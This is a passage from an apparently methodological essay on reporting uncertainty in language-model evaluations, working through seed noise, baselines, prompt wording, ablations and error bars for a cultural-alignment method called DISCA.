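Scaling the unmodified model's preferences can greatly change its error, even though the model still favours the same group in every scenario. The model's preference between the two groups is a number that a curve converts into a probability. Dividing that number by a temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probability towards .5. Suppose the model spares the young with a probability of .95 at $T = 1$ and people do so in 75% of cases, an error of .20. With $T = 3$, the probability becomes .73 and the error falls to .02. With $T = 8$, the probability becomes .59 and the error is .16.

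Dao-Sy and colleagues applied this to the vanilla outputs of all seven models in their main comparison, using one temperature at a time for all countries and attributes.

| Model | Vanilla | $T = 3$ | $T = 8$ | DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .849 | .826 | .720 | .668 |
| Magistral-Small | .403 | .348 | .363 | .350 |
| Phi-4 | .454 | .420 | .381 | .346 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .575 | .527 | .426 | .466 |
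| Qwen2.5-7B | .453 | .422 | .359 | .362 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | .638 | .601 | .520 | .571 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | .495 | .460 | .425 | .478 |

With $T = 8$, four of the seven models do better unmodified than with DISCA. If each model gets its best temperature, Magistral becomes the fifth. On Qwen2.5-7B, dividing by 3 lowers the vanilla score by .031, so a difference in scaling could explain the .026 gap between that model's two references.

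Dao-Sy and colleagues call the check an oracle diagnostic because choosing the best temperature requires the human targets, which DISCA does not use. Overfitting is a minor concern, since a single temperature per model cannot be tuned to each of the 20 countries. The bigger problem is that a user without the targets wouldn't know which temperature to pick, and for Magistral, a temperature of 8 is worse than 3. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend that future comparisons include a temperature chosen without the targets.

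The check shows that MIS can fall without any knowledge of a country, but not that DISCA works only by making the model less confident. On Phi-4, $T = 8$ achieves about two thirds of DISCA's gain. The correlation between the model's six rates and the human rates helps explain the rest, because it stays the same if all six rates move towards .5 by the same proportion. DISCA raised Phi-4's average correlation from .08 to .56, so it probably also made the model better at matching which attributes people favour most. On Phi-3.5-mini, MIS fell by .067 but the correlation hardly moved (−.38 to −.35), which looks much more like a change in confidence alone.

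### Different scores with the same seed

Two DISCA runs on Qwen2.5-7B used controller seed 42. The run in the main comparison gave a macro MIS of .362, and the one in the later three-seed set gave .3561. The gap of .0059 is about 30 times the measured seed standard deviation and exceeds .0035, the higher of the two thresholds calculated earlier for independent runs.

The vanilla score also fell, from .453 to .4488, even though it involves no controller draws. So at least part of the difference arose before the random search. Because both scores fell, the average gain barely changed.

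The later logs do not include the model revision, which is the particular version of the weight files. A developer can replace these files without changing the model's name, but the missing record is not evidence that this happened. Dao-Sy and colleagues report the numerical precision of the main run (16-bit) but not of the later ones, and lower precision can shift the model's preferences.

Between the two sets, the typical country's gain changed by about .02, but the gains of Brazil, Germany and Japan changed by about .1 and account for roughly 80% of the total squared change. New weights or new scenarios would probably have affected most countries, so a change in the prompts for a few languages may explain the difference better. The three are also among the five countries that Dao-Sy and colleagues used to develop the controller. Three countries picked at random would all be among those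 five about 1% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the pattern was noticed after looking at the data. Comparing the prompts and vanilla probabilities scenario by scenario would be a better test.

Two runs give only a crude estimate of how much the score varies between repeats of the whole evaluation. If the two scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is $.0059/\sqrt{2}$, or .0042, with a 95% interval from .0019 to .13. Even the lower end is about nine times the controller-seed figure.

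### Switching off parts of the method

Dao-Sy and colleagues used the logs of the main runs to recalculate each score with one part of DISCA switched off. With every part on, the same recalculation reproduces the published country scores almost exactly, so recalculation error is not a concern. A positive number in the table means that switching the part off made the score worse.

| Part removed | Change in macro MIS across seven models |
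|---|---|
| Running average for the country | −.048 (Magistral) to +.162 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Safeguard that shrinks the search's adjustment when its two results disagree (the gate) | +.0005 to +.0028 |
| The search's adjustment itself | Lower on all seven, by at most .0042 |

The .0002 floor comes from the two Qwen2.5 models, so it is only a rough guide for the six models in the table, out of seven, that have one seed. This hardly matters for the running average, since most of the effects are at least 100 times the floor. It would matter for the gate if the two versions came from separate runs.

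The replay uses the same draws with and without the gate, so noise shared by the two versions cancels in the difference between their scores. If an unlucky set of draws raises the score by .0003 with the gate and by .00031 without it, the difference is off by only .00001. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate multiplies the adjustment by .98 on average, so the two versions are almost identical and nearly all of their noise cancels.

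Less noise cancels when the replay removes the search's adjustment, because only the full version contains the noise from that adjustment. The difference between the full and reduced versions can therefore vary by about as much as a single score. The relevant figure is .0002, and an effect of .004 would be well above it. The search then looks slightly harmful on average, with the gate limiting the harm.

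A difference measured precisely on one set of runs may not generalise. All seven models got worse without the gate, but these results are not independent, because the models answered the same benchmark's scenarios with the same controller seed and may have used the same underlying random numbers. The probability of all seven getting worse by chance therefore can't be calculated as 1 in 128, as it could for seven independent coin tosses. An effect can also depend on the model. The running average helps six models but clearly hurts Magistral.

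The size of an effect can also differ between two sets of runs of the same model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler version that keeps only the personas' average and the running average beat full DISCA by .024 in the main comparison and by .0033 in the three-seed runs. Both differences are well above the controller noise, but the first is about seven times the second. Both sets of runs support the claim that the simpler version does at least as well here, but neither reliably estimates how much better it is.

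### Whether the country profile matters

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested whether the personas have to match the target country by giving the controller another country's profile, either one chosen at random or the one that differed most. They kept the scenarios and the controller seed (42) fixed.

| Model | Profile | Macro MIS | Increase | 95% interval across countries | Correct profile better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
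| 7B | Correct | .3561 | | | |
| 7B | Random other | .3571 | .0010 | Includes zero | 11 of 20 |
| 7B | Most distant | .3589 | .0028 | Includes zero | 11 of 20 |
| 14B | Correct | .3949 | | | |
| 14B | Random other | .4124 | .0176 | −.0002 to .0357 | 12 of 20 |
| 14B | Most distant | .4162 | .0213 | .0010 to .0442 | 10 of 20 |

On the 7B model, DISCA keeps most of its gain when it uses the wrong country's profile. Even the most distant profile reduces the gain by only .0028, about 4% of the smaller of the two gains over vanilla. The correct profile therefore cannot be the main source of the average improvement on this model, though it could still matter for particular countries.

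The 14B results are harder to interpret. An increase of .0176 is almost 90 times the seed standard deviation, but the interval across countries just includes zero. The interval also includes .03, so the correct profile could still have a substantial benefit. With either wrong profile, DISCA scores better than the separate vanilla run (.4682) but worse than the vanilla answers from the DISCA runs (.4032). Whether the wrong country's profile is better than none therefore depends on which vanilla result is the reference, and the difference between the two is unexplained.

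The swap is also weaker than it may seem. Each persona describes ten survey measures at one of four levels, so two countries can share much of a profile. The scenarios remain in the target country's language, which may itself affect the model's choices. The random swap is a single assignment of profiles to countries, so another could give a different result even with the same controller seed.

In a second check, Dao-Sy and colleagues kept DISCA's outputs fixed and compared each country's six rates with the human targets of a randomly assigned other country. They repeated this 1,000 times for each Qwen2.5 model and seed, and counted how often the random pairings scored as well as the true one. The p-values ranged from about .75 to 1.00, so the true pairing was no better than a typical random one. The same was true of vanilla.

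An invented example with one attribute shows how this can happen despite a large gain. People spare the young in 70% of cases in one country and 80% in another, while the unmodified model does so in 40% of cases in both. A method raises the model's rate to 74% in both, which reduces the errors from 30 and 40 percentage points to 4 and 6. Swapping the human targets gives errors of 6 and 4, so the total is the same. The method has moved the model towards what people in both countries prefer without capturing how those preferences differ.

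The reassignment check counts against the claim that DISCA's outputs for each country fit that country better than they fit others, but it doesn't cast doubt on the average gain. It also can't rule out some country-specific improvement, because vanilla's differences between countries may have run in the wrong direction and DISCA may have corrected them only partly. The test could also miss a real match if human preferences differ between countries by only a few percentage points, since sampling 52 scenarios per attribute adds an error of about four points to each rate.

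### Prompt wording

All three controller seeds used the same prompts, but changing the wording can change the score far more than changing the seed. On Qwen2.5-7B with seed 42, Dao-Sy and colleagues tested three wordings of the instructions in Brazil, China, Germany, Japan and the United States. The average MIS was .420 with the usual wording, and .445 and .408 with the two alternatives. This range of .037 is roughly 90 times the controller noise expected for a five-country average. Reordering the ten survey descriptions had a smaller effect, with a range of .008. No paired test was significant with only five countries, so it is unclear whether the same wording would be best elsewhere.

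Nguyen and Ahmad compared wording with seeds more systematically in their survey study. Besides the ten repeats with different seeds, they asked each question with 30 versions of the system prompt, the general instruction that comes before the question. The versions combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". If $r$ is model $m$'s answer to question $q$ and $\bar r$ is its average answer, the three standard deviations are

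$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \text{SD}\left(r_{m,q}^{\text{seed }1}, \ldots, r_{m,q}^{\text{seed }10}\right)$$

$$\sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \text{SD}\left(r_{m,q}^{\text{prompt }1}, \ldots, r_{m,q}^{\text{prompt }30}\right)$$

$$\sigma_{\text{culture}} = \text{SD}\left(\bar r_{1,q}, \ldots, \bar r_{M,q}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of models. They combine them into a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

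A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the spread between models. The median ratio over 117 valid model-question pairs was 0.87, and 14 pairs exceeded 2. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if the two sources are independent, because the variances of independent sources add. Two such sources with standard deviations of 1 point each would combine to 1.4 points, not 2. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a conservative upper limit.

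Claude Sonnet 4.6 most clearly shows the wording effects that repeated runs miss. Its answers did not vary across seeds at its deterministic settings, but 25 of the 29 alternative prompts changed its answer on how justifiable homosexuality is, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points on the ten-point scale. The median ratio for this question across the models was still only .57, which Nguyen and Ahmad attribute to four other models that always gave the highest answer. A question can therefore have a low median even when one model's answer depends heavily on the prompt.

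The two sources are harder to separate for GPT-4o, whose ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad sampled its answers at the default temperature even when they varied the prompt, so $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ includes some sampling noise, which the ratio then counts twice. The models they ran on their own machines don't have this problem because they answered the 30 prompts at temperature zero.

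Tone also moved some models' positions on the map of cultural values. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Both non-standard tones tended to shift the models in the same direction, towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging over a larger number of friendly prompts would not remove such a shift, so the comparison has to include different tones.

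Researchers can treat wording as another random draw if they can define a set of equivalent prompts. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to decide how many are needed. They run a reference model with 100 variations of the prompts, such as paraphrased instructions or different answer labels, and treat the average over all 100 as the true score. They then draw smaller sets of variations and look for the smallest size at which 95% of the sets have an average within one percentage point of that score. They require the same precision for the variance. This method may somewhat underestimate the number needed when that number is a large share of the 100, because a set that contains most of the variations will almost automatically have an average close to the full one.

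Lior and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three question-answering benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could choose a prompt to support a preferred ranking. The number of prompts needed varied with the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a cheap model can provide a cautious estimate of how many prompts an expensive one needs.

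The standard deviation of MIS across DISCA's three wordings is .019. At that spread, it would take about ten wordings to get the average MIS within .01 of its long-run value 90% of the time ($(1.645 \times .019/.01)^2 \approx 10$), though three wordings allow only a rough estimate. Estimating the gain over vanilla that precisely might take fewer if a new wording shifts both scores in the same direction. Dao-Sy and colleagues report only DISCA's scores for the three wordings, so measuring how wording affects the gain would also require vanilla scores for the same prompts.

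## Reporting the uncertainty

Readers can allow for differences in seeds, countries, baselines and prompts only if authors report which of these a figure covers. The table lists what to report for a stochastic alignment method, using Dao-Sy and colleagues' three-seed DISCA runs on Qwen2.5-7B as an example.

| What to report | DISCA on Qwen2.5-7B, three-seed runs |
|---|---|
| What the repeats redrew | The controller's random draws (seeds 42, 101 and 2026) |
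| What stayed fixed | Weights, prompts, personas, human targets, and 310 scenarios per country in the same order |
| Score for each seed | .3561 for seed 42; for the other two, only the three-seed average of .3563 |
| Meaning of each "±" | .0002 is the standard deviation of the macro MIS across seeds |
| What the interval resampled | Countries, then the scenarios for each attribute within a country |
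| Paired difference | .0925 below vanilla on the same countries and scenarios |
| Every country's result | 18 gains, and losses in Germany (.0110) and Iran (.0648) |
| Source of the baseline | A separate vanilla run; the vanilla answers from the DISCA runs give a gain of .0668 |
| Model revision | Not in the logs |
| Numerical precision | Not reported |
| Prompts | One of the 80 personas in full, and the survey measures behind the rest |
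| Missing results | None; the logs contain all 18,600 scenario results |

With only a few seeds, listing every score takes little more space than giving a mean and standard deviation, and it shows more. In the Greek fine-tuning study, two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7, which "73.8 ± 4.4" would not show.

Precision can affect comparisons between models as well as repeats of one model. Of the seven models in the main DISCA comparison, two ran with weights compressed to 4 bits and one ran with 16-bit weights. The logs do not record the precision for the other four, including Phi-4, although the software's default was 4 bits. Dao-Sy and colleagues report that Phi-4 with DISCA ends closer to human preferences than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, but they acknowledge that such comparisons across sizes are also comparisons across precision.

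Users often cannot identify the exact version of a model behind an API, so the query date is the best substitute. Nguyen and Ahmad report that they queried their three API models on 6 May 2026 and their open-weight models on 7 July. They also checked the API models against later data for signs of a change.

### One headline, rewritten

"DISCA reduces misalignment by 20% on Qwen2.5-7B" is accurate for one run, one seed and one baseline. A fuller version could read:

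In a single run with controller seed 42, DISCA lowered the average distance from human preferences in 20 countries from .453 to .362 on Qwen2.5-7B, a reduction of 20.1%. The distance fell in 17 countries and rose in Germany, Iran and Japan. In separate diagnostic runs with three controller seeds, the average reduction was .0925 (95% interval .0762 to .1447, from resampling countries and scenarios) and the distance fell in 18 countries, measured against a separate run of the unmodified model. The reduction was .0668, and the distance fell in 15 countries, when the baseline was the unmodified model's answers from the diagnostic runs. The logs of the diagnostic runs do not include the model revision.

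The paragraph keeps the two sets of runs separate because their DISCA scores differ by about 30 times the seed standard deviation. Writing "20.1% (95% interval .0762 to .1447)" would pair a result from one set with an interval from the other.

Papers should also state how they calculate percentages. The 20.1% reduction is calculated from the two 20-country averages. Calculating a percentage for each country and then averaging gives 18.2%, because the losses in Germany, Iran and Japan are large relative to those countries' low starting distances. In the three-seed runs, the reduction is 20.6% with the separate baseline and 15.8% with the other baseline. A one-sentence summary in an abstract could therefore say that DISCA reduced misalignment on Qwen2.5-7B by 16% to 21%, depending on the run and the baseline.

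### Three misleading error bars

A paper would do better to report the gain in the three-seed runs as ".0925 (standard deviation across three controller seeds about .0002; 95% interval across countries and scenarios .0762 to .1447)" than as ".0925 ± .0002". Many readers would take the shorter version to mean that the true gain lies between .0923 and .0927. But the .0002 covers only the controller's random draws, and switching to the other vanilla reference changes the gain by more than 100 times that amount.

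Another mistake is to present a standard error as the spread between runs. In the reasoning tests by Zhu and colleagues, the 7B model averaged 54.4 on AIME24 over 64 runs, with a standard error of 0.8. "54.4 ± 0.8" fairly describes the average, but it might lead someone who runs the test once to expect a score between 53 and 56. Individual runs scored between 36.7 and 70.0. Reporting "mean 54.4 over 64 runs; standard deviation between runs 6.6; standard error of the mean 0.8" avoids the confusion.

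The third mistake is to borrow a noise floor from another model. Dao-Sy and colleagues describe their .0002 as "far below any difference discussed in the paper". This is too strong, because the smallest effect of the gate is .0005, only two and a half times as large. That effect also comes from a model that they ran with a single seed. (It is still credible, but only because both versions share the same random draws.)

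We can expect the noise to vary between models because DISCA's random search covers a wider range when a model's four personas disagree more. The average variance between personas was .063 on Qwen2.5-7B and .65 on Qwen2.5-14B. Seed noise was small on both, so the link may be weak, but two models from one family provide little evidence about the other four families in the comparison. For Phi-4, a correct statement would be: "We ran one seed. On two Qwen2.5 models, the standard deviation across three seeds was about .0002; we have not measured it on Phi-4."

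### Refusals, ties and failed runs

In their survey study, Nguyen and Ahmad mark a model's seed standard deviation on a question as undefined instead of zero if the model gives fewer than two valid answers. Otherwise a model that always refused would look perfectly stable. Llama3.1-8B, for example, refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. A zero can appear by accident, because some software returns zero as the standard deviation of a single value.

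The summaries leave out undefined results and report how many valid ones remain. Of 120 model-question pairs, 117 were valid, and noise exceeded the spread between models in 49 of them, or 42%. The share would be 41% if noise were below the spread in all three missing pairs and 43% if it were above the spread in all three, so they hardly affect this figure. Missing results matter much more for the map of cultural values. Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position on it because each refused at least one of the questions it requires. The finding that every model lands in the self-expression half of the map therefore covers 10 of the 12 models. Refusals are also unlikely to be random, since models tend to refuse the most contested questions.

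DISCA's results can't contain refusals because the method compares only the scores of the tokens A and B. A model that would refuse 95% of the time is still assigned a moral preference, based on the remaining 5%. Authors who use this approach should report how much of the model's probability falls on A and B.

Ties raise a similar problem. In a test of free-form writing, Dao-Sy and colleagues asked a judge model which of two passages, one chosen by DISCA and one by vanilla, was the better cultural fit. DISCA won 293 of the 384 pairs with a winner, or 76%. The other 131 pairs were ties, and counting each as half a win would lower the rate to 70%. The paper's rate for a second judge does count ties as half a win, so the two published rates are not directly comparable. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would let readers calculate either rate.

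Researchers need a rule for separating technical failures from bad results. If a machine crashes, the researcher can restart the same seed and report the restart. If a run finishes with a poor score, that score belongs in the average. Leaving out the worst of the three Greek training runs would raise the mean from 73.8 to 76.3 and cut the standard deviation from 4.4 to about 0.1, making the method look better and roughly 30 times more stable than it was. Replacing the bad seed with a new one has much the same effect, so papers should give the number of runs started, finished and excluded, with a reason for each exclusion.

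Some failures still produce a valid score. When one of DISCA's random searches relies on very few of its draws, the software sets that search's adjustment to zero and continues. The published diagnostics suggest that this was rare on the two Qwen2.5 models, but papers should report how often such fallbacks occur. For free-form writing, Dao-Sy and colleagues state that they retry empty passages once with a documented seed.

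### Choosing seeds and stopping rules in advance

Researchers who choose seeds after seeing the scores can end up reporting the best ones, even unintentionally. Even if they report every seed, the rule they use to stop adding seeds can distort the result. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher adds seeds in equal batches, tests the difference at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as it is significant. The chance of a false positive is about 14% with up to five batches and about 19% with up to ten. Each test is valid by itself, but repeated testing creates more opportunities for a false positive.

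A short plan written before the first run avoids most of these problems. It lists the seeds, the main score, the baseline and how failed runs will be handled. It can also allow for more seeds if the noise is larger than expected, with a rule such as "run five seeds, and run five more if the standard deviation exceeds 1 point". This rule depends on the spread of the scores, not on which method is ahead, so it distorts the results much less than stopping at the first significant difference.

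Dao-Sy and colleagues do not describe such a plan for their seeds. They used the same three seeds for the trolley problems, NormAd and a set of survey questions, so they probably didn't pick seeds to suit each result, though reusing seeds is weaker evidence of this than a dated plan. The choice of baseline probably matters more, since most of the gain on Qwen2.5-14B depends on it.

### When only one run is affordable

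A single run can still support a claim if the paper identifies it as a single run and reports how large the noise would have to be to undermine the claim. On Phi-4, DISCA's gain is .108. Controller noise alone would produce a gain that large 5% of the time only if the seed standard deviation were about .055, roughly 275 times the value measured on the Qwen2.5 models. For Gemma-4-E2B, whose gain is only .017, the factor is about 43. Neither seems plausible, but reporting the calculation lets readers judge for themselves. The calculation does not cover noise from scenarios, countries or prompts.

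The Phi-4 result could be reported this way: "We ran DISCA once, with controller seed 42, and do not know how much the score varies between seeds on this model. To explain the gain, that variation would have to be about 275 times what we measured on two other models." The countries and scenarios from the single run could also be resampled, since that requires no new seeds. One run cannot support a ranking of two methods whose scores are close, or a statement that a method is stable.

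Setting the temperature to zero does not make a single run precise, and Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1. Repeated answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling answers cannot reduce it.

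### Current guidance and practice

Miller makes five recommendations: report standard errors, adjust them for related questions, reduce the randomness in each answer, compare models question by question, and calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. He suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, with the number of questions alongside.

The adjustment for related questions can be large. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. Treating the translations as related raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rises from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, but Miller considers those for reading tests too narrow because they ignore that some questions are related.

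For comparisons, Miller recommends a second table with the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In his invented example, Galleon beats Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one test and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 on two others. Only Galleon's lead has an interval that excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8), so the evidence favours Galleon on that test and is inconclusive on the other two, even though Dreadnought wins more tests. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the correlation between leading models' scores is typically between .3 and .7, which is high enough for this kind of comparison to help.

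A power calculation done in advance can show that a test is too small. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, even with no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions and one sampled answer to each, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers to each question would reduce that to 7.5 points.

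These recommendations treat the model as fixed. A paper could follow all five and still leave out the noise from training seeds, so papers on stochastic training methods need to report that noise separately.

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, asks about error bars in a checklist that authors submit with their papers. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces how the question grew. In 2021, it asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for instance across random seeds. The 2023 version added other information about statistical significance. The 2024 and 2025 guidelines also asked authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist is still in the 2026 template. Neither it nor the appendices count towards the nine-page limit, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit the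 score for each seed.

The checklist does not require repeated runs. According to *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions, authors may answer "no" if they give a proper justification, such as the amount of computation error bars would take. Reviewers see the answers, which also appear in the published paper. But readers learn little from a "yes" about what the authors repeated. The DISCA paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2026, contains seed repeats and a careful bootstrap for two models, so its authors could fairly answer "yes" even though its main results table has one seed per model and no error bars.

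Two posts for the ICLR conference criticise wider practice in general terms. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* calls the adoption of statistical tools uneven, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the rigour their conclusions require. Neither measures how common the problem is. An audit that did so would have to count papers with repeated runs of the main result separately from papers with any error bar at all. The DISCA paper would fall only in the second group, because it reports an error bar but no repeated runs of its main result.

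### Cost and false precision

The objection that running more seeds takes too much computing is strongest for training. Five seeds take five times the computing of one, and requiring them everywhere would favour large companies over small laboratories. Dao-Sy and colleagues, for example, worked with free computing time from Kaggle and a single H100 processor. But the objection is weak for a method like DISCA, because replaying the random search on saved outputs takes almost no computing.

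When compute limits the number of repeats, researchers can concentrate them where they expect noise or where a conclusion depends on a small difference. Recht criticizes the growing requirements but still thinks it is useful to check whether a result is stable, as in training an image classifier, or wildly variable, as in reinforcement learning on a simulated robot. For DISCA, repeating one model from each of two families would have tested the borrowed noise floor better than repeating two Qwen2.5 models, but the choice of models depended on which logs were complete.

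Recht's wider complaint is about what he calls "statistics creep". He alludes to the statistician Leo Breiman's division of the field into two cultures, one that builds statistical models of data and one that judges algorithms by how well they predict. He suggests that the modeling culture is stifling the predictive one, which has been more successful. The argument has some merit, since machine learning has made much of its progress by comparing scores on shared tests, with little formal statistics, and large improvements rarely need a significance test. It is weaker for small differences and for gains that depend on the choice of baseline.

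Intervals can also give false precision. In DISCA, for example, the gain of .0668 on Qwen2.5-7B with the other vanilla reference lies outside the published 95% interval. A reader who trusted the interval to cover all the uncertainty would have ruled out a value that the same paper reports. Intervals from three seeds can instead be so wide, and depend so heavily on the bell-curve assumption, that the three scores alone would be more informative.

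It is better to label the interval with what it covers and put the result for the other baseline next to it than to leave the interval out, which would make "20.1%" look even more precise. Using fewer decimals would also help. The two baselines differ by .026, so "a gain of about .07 to .09" describes the evidence on Qwen2.5-7B better than ".0925" does.
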